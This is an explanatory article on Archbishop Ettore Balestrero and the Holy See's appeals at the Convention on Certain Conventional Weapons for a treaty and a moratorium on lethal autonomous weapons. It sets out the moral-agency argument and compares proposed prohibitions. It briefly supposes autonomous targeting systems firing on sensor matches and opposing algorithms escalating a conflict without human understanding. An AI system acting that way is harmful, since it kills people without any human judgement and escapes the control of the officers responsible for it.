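# Ettore Balestrero and the Holy See's call for a treaty on autonomous weapons, 2023–2026

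## Who is Ettore Balestrero, and where does he make these appeals?

Ettore Balestrero is an archbishop and a diplomat of the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church. He has been its permanent observer to the United Nations in Geneva since 2023, according to the National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* (2024). He is also an apostolic nuncio, or papal ambassador. His post also covers the other international organisations in Geneva, so weapons are only one of his subjects.

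Balestrero has asked states for a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), meaning a treaty or protocol that binds the states that join it. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Until the instrument exists, he asks for a moratorium, a temporary halt to developing and using the weapons. He has made both requests in meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons.

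Popes have made similar appeals, and so have other Vatican diplomats. On 24 October 2025, the Holy See's separate mission in New York backed the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty prohibiting LAWS (Holy See, 2025). A headline about "the Vatican" and killer robots may therefore refer to someone other than Balestrero.

### What the Holy See is

The Holy See is distinct from Vatican City, the tiny state in Rome that gives it a territory. It has its own legal standing in international law, and signs treaties and exchanges ambassadors in its own name. At the UN it is a non-voting "permanent observer", according to The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules*.

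The CCW has a separate membership, and the Holy See is not an observer there but a High Contracting Party, the convention's name for a state that has joined. It acceded in July 1997. It can file a working paper, a written proposal that becomes an official conference document, and in principle it can withhold its agreement from a decision, just as Russia or the United States can. It has no arsenal of autonomous weapons to bargain with, so its influence depends on persuading other delegations.

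### How the CCW works

As its full name indicates, the convention covers weapons that cause needlessly severe injuries or that cannot be confined to military targets. Landmines are the familiar example. Payne (2026), in *Santa Sé pede à ONU proibição de armas autônomas com inteligência artificial*, describes the treaty as restricting weapons that endanger civilians. The main text contains mostly general provisions. The bans and limits are in five protocols, each on one kind of weapon: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. Rules on LAWS would most naturally become a sixth protocol.

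States accept each CCW protocol separately, so a new one would bind only the states that chose to join it. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any single country can thwart an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A state can therefore block a protocol that it would have been free not to join.

The consensus rule mostly affects the drafting. Delegations put contested words in square brackets and propose milder ones, and the text weakens until nobody objects. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows this process almost hour by hour in November 2026. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so the tone is partisan, but the account of the wording is specific. The rule also applies to procedure, and Russia blocked the agenda on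 the first day of that conference. Defenders of consensus usually argue that a treaty rejected by the main military powers will not restrain the armies most likely to field these weapons. Critics reply that requiring everyone's consent lets those same powers control how weak the text becomes.

Three kinds of meeting matter for Balestrero's appeals. One is the parties' annual meeting, where they set the timetable, among other things. In 2025, for example, they gave the expert group ten days of talks in 2026, according to a United Nations transcript (2026).

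Every few years, a larger Review Conference replaces the annual meeting. Because it can decide to negotiate a new protocol, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) to launch negotiations at the seventh one, in November 2026. Proposals for additional protocols go first to the conference's Main Committee II, which also had LAWS on its programme, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript of the September preparatory meeting.

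Between these meetings, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body on autonomous weapons, does the detailed work. Despite its name, it is a meeting of national delegations. They go through the "rolling text", a draft of the elements of a possible instrument that the chair repeatedly revises. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes the text as divided into boxes, one for each element. At the September 2025 session, chaired by Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, delegations argued over how to characterise LAWS and over the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

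The GGE cannot adopt a treaty and instead reports to its parent body. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was the first to run for three years, with a report due at the Seventh Review Conference, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The GGE also works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal there or in the parent body.

### Which weapons, and which rules of war

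States have not agreed on a legal definition of LAWS. The most widely used description comes from the ICRC. Glatz, in *Vatican official*, quotes an earlier version, which covers "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions". The critical functions are selecting a target (searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it) and attacking it. The ICRC's 2026 version says that autonomous weapons "select and apply force to targets without human intervention".

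This description classifies weapons by who or what picks the target. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person chooses what to hit, however advanced its electronics. A landmine is one, or at least a crude forerunner, because the victim sets it off by stepping on it; Glatz calls it the first such weapon. Artificial intelligence is not part of this definition, but Zengarini's *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* describes LAWS as high-tech weapons powered by the most advanced AI. A treaty based on the first description would cover some fairly simple machines that a treaty based on the second might miss. The line is also unclear for weapons whose computers already help soldiers aim and fire.

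The ICRC draws a further consequence from its definition. The person who activates such a weapon probably will not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. This is where international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, comes in. Three of its rules recur in the Holy See's statements:

- **Distinction** requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
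- **Proportionality** forbids an attack when the civilian harm to expect from it would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. No formula settles this, because the attacker has to weigh lives against a gain of a quite different kind.
- **The Martens Clause**, which dates from 1899, offers people some protection even where no specific rule applies. It appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

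The third suits a delegation whose case is largely ethical, though it looks like a legal technicality. In his speech to the GGE on 26 August 2024, Balestrero pointed to growing public concern about AI weapons and called it a "conscience publique" that states cannot ignore (*Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, 2024). The French phrase echoes the clause, but he did not name the clause or argue that public concern already makes the weapons unlawful.

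### The position he inherited

The Holy See's campaign predates Balestrero. Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then its representative in Geneva, spoke on autonomous weapons and drones at the CCW's annual meeting on 14 November 2013. *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* (Tomasi, 2013) gives the text. In May 2014 he addressed a CCW meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems and warned of what Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* (2014) calls the "dehumanization of warfare".

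His successor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovic, pressed for a ban before the weapons existed. Catholic News Agency's *Holy See renews appeal to ban killer robots* (2018) reports that he spoke at the annual meeting of the parties on 22 November 2018. Jurkovic argued that precaution and prevention were the only options that would last, because waiting would invite an arms race and deepen inequality between states. He asked the parties to prohibit LAWS as they had prohibited other weapons. Glatz reports that his models were the international ban on landmines and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. States negotiated both treaties outside the CCW, so they are awkward precedents for a decision within it.

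The argument for prevention fits the facts less well than it did then. By August 2026 the ICRC was writing that autonomous weapons are "already a reality". ABC News, more cautiously, cites activists who say that armed drones able to strike independently have been used in a few conflict zones but not widely deployed. Balestrero's language had changed with events by August 2024, when he complained that battlefields were becoming "testing grounds" for ever more sophisticated weapons. In the same speech he requested a moratorium on use, which makes most sense for weapons that armies have or are about to have.

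Most of the position he now defends took shape in 2021. On 3 August that year, the Geneva mission told the GGE that LAWS could violate international treaties by mistakenly hitting innocent civilians, and raised the possibility of swarms of "kamikaze" mini drones, as Catholic Review's *Vatican* (2021) reports. The Holy See filed a working paper, "Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems" (CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3), for December's Sixth Review Conference.

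Monsignor John Putzer, the mission's chargé d'affaires, spoke at the same conference on 15 December. He was disappointed that the GGE had failed to agree on a way forward the week before. According to Zengarini, he asked for negotiations on a legally binding instrument, a moratorium in the meantime, and a new international organisation for artificial intelligence that would help all states share the technology for peaceful uses. He also asked for "adequate, meaningful, and consistent human supervision" of weapons and explained each adjective. Adequate supervision keeps the use of a weapon within ethical principles and IHL. Meaningful supervision keeps the human person as the reference point even where the law has no specific rule, and Putzer cited the Martens Clause on this point. Consistent supervision means that a weapon can never contradict the purpose its human commander has set.

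Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Holy See's foreign minister, repeated these proposals to the UN General Assembly in New York on 26 September 2023, the year Balestrero took up his post. The Star reported that Gallagher asked for treaty talks, a moratorium until they conclude, and an AI organisation. He used the same adjectives as Putzer but said "oversight" where Putzer said "supervision".

Balestrero openly borrows in the same way. In August 2024 he told the GGE that no set of algorithms can replicate the human capacity for moral judgement, a claim at the centre of his case against LAWS. A footnote to that sentence cites the 2021 working paper. He has kept to an established position, as ambassadors normally do, so it is hard to say how much of the thinking is his.

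### What he and his mission said in Geneva, 2023–2026

The surviving record of the three-year campaign includes only two speeches on LAWS that are certainly Balestrero's. *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* (Merlo, 2024) reported the first on 4 March 2024, with extracts. The second, of 26 August 2024, survives in full.

The main document of 2026 is a working paper for the Seventh Review Conference. Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists its four parts as an introduction and sections on human dignity, "effective and self-aware human agency", and the way forward. According to InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), the paper also includes the 2021 proposal for an international AI organisation.

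In February 2026, Monsignor Daniel Pacho gave a speech in Geneva that is easy to mistake for one of Balestrero's. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reports that he called for a moratorium at the Conference on Disarmament, a separate UN-linked negotiating body. Pacho works in Rome as undersecretary for the multilateral sector of the Secretariat of State, according to Watkins's *Holy See* (2026).

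The table lists these alongside the CCW meetings where Balestrero or his staff could have spoken. The 2025 dates come from Reaching Critical Will's *2025 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2025). "No text found" means that searches by title found no statement on LAWS by Balestrero or his mission.

| Date | Forum | Speaker or author | Type of document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | CCW annual meeting | – | No text found |
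| March 2024 | GGE, first session | Balestrero | Speech, in extracts (Merlo) |
| 26 August 2024 | GGE, second session | Balestrero | Speech, full text (Balestrero) |
| 2024 | CCW annual meeting | – | No text found |
| 3–7 March 2025 | GGE | – | No text found |
| 1–5 September 2025 | GGE | – | No text found |
| 12 November 2025 | CCW annual meeting | – | No text found |
| February 2026 | Conference on Disarmament | Pacho | Speech, in a news report (Crux) |
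| 2–6 March 2026 | GGE | – | No text found |
| 31 August–4 September 2026 | GGE | – | No text found |
| 19 November 2026 | Seventh Review Conference | Holy See | Working paper CCW/CONF.VII/WP.10 (Catholic Culture) |

The gaps are weak evidence that the Holy See stayed silent, because a delegation can speak without publishing its remarks. Slightly stronger evidence comes from a working paper on the GGE's progress that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted to the annual meeting that November. The 44 states listed on its first page do not include the Holy See, though it may have preferred to speak for itself.

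Catholic Culture, InfoVaticana and Payne all attribute the 2026 paper to the Holy See, and none mentions Balestrero. He heads the mission that published it, so he presumably approved it, but the words are the Holy See's rather than his. Payne dates the paper to 19 November, the fourth day of a conference scheduled to last five days.

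## Why does he say that a machine must never decide to kill?

Balestrero's case against LAWS rests on moral agency, the capacity to judge right from wrong and to answer for what one has done. People have it, in his view, and machines do not. He made the points separately in his speeches of March and August 2024, but they fit together as an argument:

1. Machines are objects and not subjects. They cannot truly think, feel or decide, and nobody can hold them accountable.
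2. So an autonomous weapon cannot be morally responsible for a killing.
3. Only human beings have the capacity for moral judgement, and no set of algorithms can reproduce it.
4. A decision to kill requires moral judgement by somebody who can bear responsibility for it.
5. So a person must make that decision, and never a machine.

Merlo's extracts from the March speech contain the first two steps, and Balestrero added the third in August. He left the fourth implicit, but came closest to stating it when he quoted Pope Francis, who had told the G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

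When Balestrero says that a machine must never decide to kill, he seems to be objecting to killing someone when nobody has judged that the person should die. This can happen even if machines cannot decide anything, because a weapon can fire when its sensors match a pattern.

In August he gave little support for the idea that humans are unique in this way, beyond saying that they are endowed with reason. The Catholic basis for the idea is that God created human beings in his own image. Pope Leo XIV made the same distinction in October 2026 when he said that "machines are tools, not persons", as Constantin reported in *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* (2026). Delegations in Geneva that do not share the theology could still observe that no existing machine can stand trial or feel remorse. That observation would support a ban for now, but not the claim that a machine must never decide to kill.

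### Choosing and deciding

In August, Balestrero also borrowed a distinction between a "choice" and a "decision" from Francis's G7 speech. A machine makes a choice when its algorithm picks one of several options. A decision requires a practical evaluation, and an ethical decision takes into account the values at stake and the duties that follow from them, as well as the outcome.

His speech gives no example, so suppose a drone is searching a field for enemy fighters. It finds a man with a rifle, and the software scores him as 94% likely to be a fighter, above the 90% threshold for firing. The man drops the rifle and half raises his arms. IHL forbids an attack on someone who is surrendering, but this man might instead be wounded or reaching for something. If the score stays above 90%, the drone fires, and that is a choice in Francis's sense. A soldier who saw the same picture might fire too,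 but she could ask herself what she owes a man who may be surrendering, and how much risk she should accept to find out. Afterwards, others could ask her to explain what she did.

Engineers might be able to train software to recognise surrender and hold fire when in doubt, which could save lives. On Francis's account, the machine would still be making a choice rather than a decision, only with one more category and a more cautious threshold. The engineers would have decided months earlier how it should treat surrendering men in general, but nobody would have considered this particular man. The distinction between a choice and a decision therefore does not depend on the drone's behaviour, which might be exactly the same as a good soldier's.

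Francis accepts that machines choose, yet he says that no machine should "choose" to take a life. The two statements are consistent if he means that a machine's choice must not replace a person's decision.

### Dignity and the public conscience

Balestrero linked human control to human dignity, again by quoting Francis, and asked the GGE to keep dignity at the core of its discussions. In testimony to the CCW published by Cal Poly, a Californian university, a philosopher argues that even weapons aimed only at lawful targets seem to violate a right not to be killed arbitrarily or unaccountably. He suggests that "human dignity" expresses this right more accurately. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First* (2019), an article in the journal *Global Policy*, argues that campaigns against LAWS should emphasize dignity over the risk to civilians.

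Balestrero's appeal to a "conscience publique" also has a legal use because, according to Human Rights Watch (2025), the Martens Clause obliges states to take ethical concerns into account. As evidence that public awareness is growing, he cited a conference on regulating autonomous weapons, held in Vienna on 29–30 April 2024, and others like it. Such conferences are weak evidence of what the public thinks, because the people who attend them are already interested in the subject.

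### What the 2026 working paper adds

The Holy See kept the core of this argument in its working paper of November 2026 and said more about what a machine lacks. According to InfoVaticana, it argued that distinction and proportionality require human virtues that are "unique and irreplaceable". Prudence and mercy seem obvious examples. The claim is most plausible for proportionality, which no formula can settle.

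Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026) quotes the Holy See's view that AI has made war more impersonal, partly by "reducing victims to data". Leaders who hand lethal decisions to AI lose sight of how the conflict harms people. The Holy See is also concerned about peace after the war, since the way armies fight affects the chances of rebuilding it.

According to Catholic Culture, the Holy See also fears that the algorithms of opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and set off a "rapid and uncontrollable escalation". For example, even if both systems worked as their designers intended, one could misclassify a manoeuvre as an attack and fire. The enemy's system could then classify the shot as an attack and fire back, and the exchange could grow before any officer understood it.

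PCh24.pl's *Stolica Apostolska podkreśla* (2026) reports the Holy See's warning that relying too heavily on automated assessments can weaken independent judgement, even under formal human oversight. An officer who approves every target the computer suggests is officially making the decision but exercising little judgement.

Much of this language comes from the Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), which Leo signed in May. It is his first encyclical, a papal letter with high teaching authority. Leo writes that moral judgement cannot be reduced to calculation because it involves "conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person". He concludes that people may not entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems. His argument makes Balestrero's claim about algorithms more specific. In the drone example, the software might classify the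 man correctly and still not recognise him as a person.

Leo also sets out criteria for military AI. Investigators must be able to identify and verify the chain of responsibility, from the people who design and train a system to those who authorise and use it. Speed and efficiency must not be the supreme motive for an irreversible decision. Armies must protect civilians, which Leo thinks is harder when technology lets them attack without seeing a human face. He also calls it important to instil values and sound judgement in artificial systems as far as possible, in the same paragraph where he forbids delegating lethal decisions to them.

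### Which claims depend on how well machines work?

Some of these claims would survive any improvement in the technology, and others might not.

| Claim | Who makes it | Would a better machine answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| A machine is not a subject and cannot be responsible | Balestrero, March 2024 | No |
| Algorithms cannot reproduce moral judgement | Balestrero, August 2024 | No, because he says this of algorithms of any complexity |
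| Killing by algorithm reduces victims to data | Leo XIV; Holy See, 2026 | No |
| Distinction and proportionality need human virtues | Holy See, 2026 | Partly: a machine might reach the same verdicts without the virtues |
| Opposing algorithms could escalate a conflict | Holy See, 2026 | Partly, though one side cannot test its system against the enemy's |
| Automated assessments weaken human judgement | Holy See, 2026 | Probably not: people tend to trust a reliable tool more |
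| AI lowers the threshold for using force | Leo XIV | No: better weapons might lower it further |

The claims of principle are hard to prove or refute. Someone who thinks human judgement is a kind of calculation done by neurons will reject them, and no battlefield record could settle the disagreement. The last two claims in the table are about people rather than machines, so evidence could count against them, but greater accuracy in the weapons would not.

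### What if a machine would spare more civilians?

Soldiers sometimes mistake civilians for fighters, and software might do so less often. Colby Adcock, the head of Scout AI, goes further. He says that AI agents can replace the whole "kill chain", the steps from identifying a target to destroying it, and that they are "way better and faster and smarter". Craig Hesketh quotes him in ICN's *The Neanderthal and the Terminator*, a Catholic commentary from November 2026. Hesketh finds the phrase chilling and compares it to Eichmann's efficiency. But if such systems did prove more accurate, refusing to use them would lead to more civilian deaths.

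Craig Douglas Albert, a Catholic who teaches intelligence and security studies at Augusta University in the United States, raises a version of this worry. *A Catholic Security Scholar's Case for Responsible Military AI* (Albert 2026) argues that democracies must be prepared to use AI responsibly in war in order to protect human dignity. Albert receives the encyclical with "deep reverence", but would continue developing military AI, with much stronger guardrails. His subject is wider than LAWS, and some of what he defends is compatible with Balestrero's position, since a program that warns an officer that a building is a hospital, for example, does not decide to kill anyone.

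Leo concedes part of the point, since he writes that AI can improve the protection of civilians. The Holy See's texts offer two replies to the rest. One dates to 2014, when Archbishop Tomasi said, in a speech that Vatican Radio published, that autonomous weapons have a deficit that respect for IHL alone cannot cure. He also said that they could not comply with IHL anyway, because they lack the necessary human qualities. Better machines might prove him wrong about compliance, but his deeper objection applies even to a weapon that breaks no rule.

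The other reply is Leo's point that AI lowers the threshold for using force. Suppose a new weapon halves the civilian deaths in each strike, and this reassures commanders enough that they order three times as many strikes. Total civilian deaths then rise by half. The encyclical offers no data on whether commanders would behave like this.

If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do, the argument from dignity would mean more civilian deaths so that a person could make each decision. Neither Balestrero's August speech nor the encyclical's paragraphs on weapons addresses this trade-off. Letting software advise a human or veto a strike can reduce the extra deaths, and it fits the Holy See's view that technical support must stay subordinate to human judgement. The trade-off would remain where an attack comes too fast for anyone to think.

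### Is the person who deploys the weapon not responsible?

The US government places the human decision earlier than Balestrero does. A Defense Department paper of March 2026, quoted by ICN, says that human judgement over the use of force requires "broader human involvement" in how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, but not manual control. On this view, the officer who launches a drone has made the decision to kill and answers for it, much as an artillery officer answers for shells that land out of sight.

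This is a good objection to the part of the argument about responsibility. Even if a machine cannot answer for a death, a person may still be able to. Leo seems to agree, because he writes only that the risk of abdicating responsibility increases when a strike becomes automated or opaque. In December 2025, as Payne reports, he complained that political and military leaders increasingly flee responsibility by delegating such decisions to machines, which implies that the leaders are still responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) likewise attributes to both popes the view that delegation insulates leaders from the moral weight of what they do.

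In a speech on 22 May 2025, the Holy See's New York mission, not Balestrero's, called human control over life and death a moral responsibility and "not only a matter of legal accountability" (Holy See, 2025). If an officer launched the drone two hours before it found the man in the field, a court could hold her to account for the launch, but she would never have considered whether he was surrendering.

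How much that matters depends on the mission. An officer who sends a drone to one trench for five minutes, with enemy soldiers in view, has made nearly every judgement the attack requires, but she has made very few if she sends it over a whole district for a week. Balestrero's argument does not establish when a human decision becomes too general to count. In August 2024 he asked for more clarity about "appropriate control" and "human judgement", two terms in the chair's rolling text.

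### What about soldiers who judge badly?

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo rejects the idea that "artificial moral agents" could tell right from wrong more consistently than people, on the ground that moral judgement is not calculation. He dismisses the idea a little too quickly. Frightened, exhausted and vengeful people commit war crimes, and a machine feels neither fear nor hatred, so a critic can agree that software has no conscience and still prefer its results to those of a panicking soldier.

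Conscience can fail people, but it can also restrain them. Human Rights Watch says compassion and empathy lead people to treat one another humanely. In October 2024 the Holy See's New York mission said that humans guided by individual conscience are "uniquely placed" to keep the use of weapons within IHL. A soldier can refuse an unlawful order, whereas software with a bad threshold will apply it every time, on every drone that runs it. Hesketh adds that the machines are as merciless as we are, because they carry out our will, so a government that wanted a massacre would face one fewer obstacle.

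Still, the soldiers who carried out past massacres had consciences too. People who are capable of mercy do not always show it, and the objection remains open if we judge only by results.

In *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) defends the principle that a machine must never decide to kill, calling moral judgement in war "an exclusively human domain". According to a USCCB backgrounder, the bishops hold that soldiers, civilians and leaders are all worse off when acts of war become less human. On this view, bad judgement is a reason to train, restrain and punish soldiers, but people must still make the judgements themselves.

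### Does the argument require giving up just war theory?

Just war theory holds that war can be a legitimate defence under strict conditions, for example when peaceful alternatives have failed and the war will not cause greater evils than it prevents. In the encyclical, Leo calls the theory "outdated" but keeps a right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". Albert disagrees that it is outdated. The Tablet's *Just war in the age of AI* (2026), by Tobias Winright and four co-authors, argues more narrowly that someone still has to work out when strict self-defence permits armed force.

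Balestrero's argument applies even in a wholly justified war, because somebody would still have to decide whether to shoot the man in the field. The Holy See kept its working paper out of the dispute over just war, as InfoVaticana observes, although Cardinal Michael Czerny was defending Leo's view of just war in Sofia that same week. This was probably sensible, since distinction and proportionality have long been part of just war thinking, and few governments would welcome a paper that questioned their right to defend themselves. Nass (2026), in *Machines must never decide over life and death*, supports the ban on the same narrow ground, that a machine without a conscience should never have the power to kill.

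Albert disagrees more sharply with Leo about rivals. He describes himself as a realist in the middle of an AI arms race and wants democracies to be ready for it. Leo calls the belief that war is inevitable "false realism" and asks for a shared international framework to slow the race. According to PCh24.pl's account of the working paper, "disarming" technology means holding back some capabilities or placing them under common limits. If a rival refuses those limits, the argument from moral agency still gives a state a reason not to let its own machines decide to kill, but it does not protect that state from the rival's machines.

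## What kind of treaty does he ask for?

On 26 August 2024, Balestrero asked states at the GGE to deliver "a solid legally binding instrument" on LAWS and, in the meantime, to establish "an immediate moratorium on their development and use".

The treaty would be a lasting commitment, and states that joined would have to bring their weapons programmes and military orders into line with it. Breaking it would violate international law, whereas a government that ignores a political declaration risks little more than embarrassment. The word "solid" suggests that Balestrero wants firm duties, but he proposed no articles.

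Under the moratorium, governments would stop developing and using LAWS. Balestrero did not say who should declare it. The CCW parties could do so by consensus, the UN General Assembly could recommend it, or governments could announce it individually. His wording does not mention storage or sale, so a state might be able to keep its existing weapons as long as it did not use them.

He set no end date for the halt either. Because it would last until the treaty exists, governments that want these weapons would have a reason to finish negotiating, while those that would welcome a permanent halt would have a reason to negotiate slowly.

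### Which weapons would the moratorium cover?

According to Catholic Culture, the Holy See calls in its November 2026 working paper for a moratorium on the development and use of LAWS in general. Taken literally, this would suspend even weapons that the treaty might later permit. Other Vatican statements are narrower. Crux and Payne mention only a moratorium on development, and in 2024 the Holy See's New York mission urged states not to develop weapons "without adequate human oversight".

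What such a treaty would cover depends on what counts as a LAWS. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its 18 December version, provisionally describes one as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand, or if it damages only objects. The description leaves room to exclude certain types later. According to the Government of the Netherlands, Robert in den Bosch, the GGE's chair, told diplomats in 2025 that one controversial point was whether to include existing defensive systems.

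*UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the CCW's parties agreed on a text defining LAWS in September 2026. The text gives negotiators a common starting point, but it is not a legal definition because no treaty contains it.

Verifying compliance may be harder than defining autonomous weapons. The same drone can wait for a pilot's approval or attack by itself, depending on its software, and a technician can change the software overnight, after an inspector has cleared the drone. Wreckage may not show whether somebody approved the target. Balestrero's speech includes no proposal for inspections.

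### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating others

Many governments want a two-tier treaty. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), made on behalf of 39 CCW parties, describes this as banning certain kinds of LAWS and limiting how states design and use the rest. The Holy See's proposals have the same structure, although it is not among the 39.

The two tiers are different from the "two levels" that InfoVaticana describes in its coverage of the 2026 paper. The levels are successive steps, first the immediate moratorium and then the binding instrument, whereas both tiers are inside the instrument and would apply at the same time.

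The Holy See has not always asked for two tiers. In 2018 Archbishop Jurkovic wanted states to prohibit LAWS outright. By March 2024 Balestrero was urging the GGE to prioritize both prohibiting and regulating autonomous weapons, according to Merlo.

In his August speech, he supported the chair's plan to analyse the weapons' functions and technology. He said this could help to identify systems "wholly or partially incompatible with IHL" and with other existing obligations, and that states could then establish prohibitions and restrictions accordingly. Presumably they would prohibit the wholly incompatible systems and restrict the partly incompatible ones, though he did not say so explicitly.

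For example, a weapon that attacks anything warm could not be used in compliance with IHL anywhere civilians might be. A weapon that recognises tanks but sometimes mistakes tractors for them might be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful in farmland at harvest time. States could prohibit the first weapon and restrict the second to areas without tractors.

Balestrero added that states should take "broader ethical considerations" into account, but he did not say whether ethics alone could justify prohibiting a weapon that complies with IHL. In the same speech he quoted Pope Francis, who wanted leaders to "ultimately ban" the use of lethal autonomous weapons. This sounds more sweeping than restrictions on some of them, but the two requests are consistent if Francis meant only weapons that leave the decision to kill to a machine.

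### What would the 2026 paper prohibit?

By November 2026 the Holy See was more definite about the treaty it wanted. Catholic Culture reports that it called for a "clear and specific prohibition" on LAWS that target human beings and on those "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". InfoVaticana adds that the treaty would regulate the remaining systems.

In the sentence Catholic Culture quotes, the Holy See attaches this prohibition to the moratorium, but InfoVaticana places it in the treaty. InfoVaticana's reading makes more sense, because if the moratorium halts every LAWS, a separate prohibition on some of them would add nothing until the moratorium ends.

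The ban on targeting people is based on ethics as well as law. Enemy soldiers are usually lawful targets under IHL. A machine that attacked only soldiers, and spared the wounded and those surrendering, might therefore break no existing rule, but the Holy See would still prohibit it.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, agree with the Holy See on this point. In August 2026 they called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), an essay on the ICRC's blog, makes a similar case and argues that talk of "thresholds" and "acceptable risk" can obscure what people are really deciding.

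The ban on accidental casualties goes further beyond IHL. An officer may lawfully bomb an ammunition depot even if the blast will probably kill a civilian watchman next door, provided the attack is proportionate. The Holy See would apparently prohibit using an autonomous weapon for the same attack, however valuable the depot. It also refers to "human" rather than "civilian" casualties, so unintended deaths among soldiers might count too.

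How strict this test is depends on whether states apply it to each attack or to the weapon as a type. If each attack has a 1% chance of killing one bystander, an officer who launches a single weapon would not expect a death, but an army that launches a thousand should expect ten. The test would therefore prohibit almost any autonomous weapon that explodes if states applied it to the type. If they applied it to each attack, it would work more like a restriction on use, which belongs in the second tier.

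### How the other proposals compare

The ICRC also proposes two tiers of rules. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of violating IHL, including unpredictable ones and those that "target humans directly". For the rest, it would limit the types of targets and the area, duration, situations and scale of use. It says it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons.

The word "directly" distinguishes weapons that search for people from weapons that search for tanks and kill the crews inside. The Holy See's phrase about LAWS that "target human beings" lacks this qualifier, so diplomats could argue over whether it covers attacks on vehicles with people inside.

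The rolling text of December 2025 is much more cautious. It prohibits LAWS that:

- by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or cannot comply with IHL for some other reason
- have effects that the user cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires
- make civilians or civilian objects the object of an attack

All three largely repeat existing law. None prohibits a weapon simply because it targets people or might kill a bystander. States would also have to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot comply with IHL, though they could keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures. This covers some of what Balestrero's moratorium leaves out.

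For weapons that remain legal, the draft requires compliance with IHL and lists measures that states "should" take. One is to restrict LAWS to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". Read literally, the limit to military objects rules out targeting individual soldiers, since a soldier is not an object, but the measure is only a recommendation and its stated purpose is to protect civilians.

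The GGE changed this draft before adopting its final report in September 2026. In a United Nations transcript from that month, one delegation still supported a group of prohibitions in the draft report, so the first tier had not disappeared. But Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, according to the United Nations' transcript of the preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

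Three weapons show how much the proposals differ. The first is a ship's missile defence, which fires at incoming missiles automatically because the crew has only seconds to react. The second is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. The third is a drone that searches for individual fighters and kills them. The table gives the likely result under each set of rules.

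| Weapon | IHL today | Rolling text, December 2025 | Red Cross proposal | Holy See prohibition, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile defence | Lawful with precautions | Regulated, unless states exclude defensive systems | Restricted | Regulated, unless it can be expected to hit people by accident |
| Loitering munition that hunts radars | Lawful if civilian harm is not excessive | Regulated if users can anticipate and limit its effects | Restricted, or prohibited if unpredictable | Depends on whether people are likely to be near the radar |
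| Drone that hunts individuals | Lawful only if it can attack the right people and spare the rest | Not prohibited as such | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The ICRC and the Holy See agree on the drone that hunts individuals, but the rolling text differs from both. The Holy See may be the strictest of the three on the weapon that hunts radars, especially if the deaths of the radar's crew count as accidental.

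The moratorium creates a different problem, because crews would have to stop using a ship's missile defence in automatic mode if it counts as a LAWS. Few navies would accept that while under missile attack, so governments would probably demand an exemption for such systems. Balestrero's August speech does not include one, although his support for studying what different weapons do could lead to one.

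### How much control is enough?

Weapons in the second tier need rules about the people in charge of them. In August 2024 the chair's draft referred to "appropriate control" and "human judgement". Balestrero appreciated both phrases but asked for "more clarity and common understanding" of them.

In den Bosch had trouble with the same question. In his 2025 briefing he asked whether people must always control a LAWS directly or whether indirect control is enough. He also asked whether taking the device out of its box counts as human intervention. "Probably not," he answered, but he admitted the line was hard to draw. His solution was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", because most delegations thought the necessary level varied with the circumstances.

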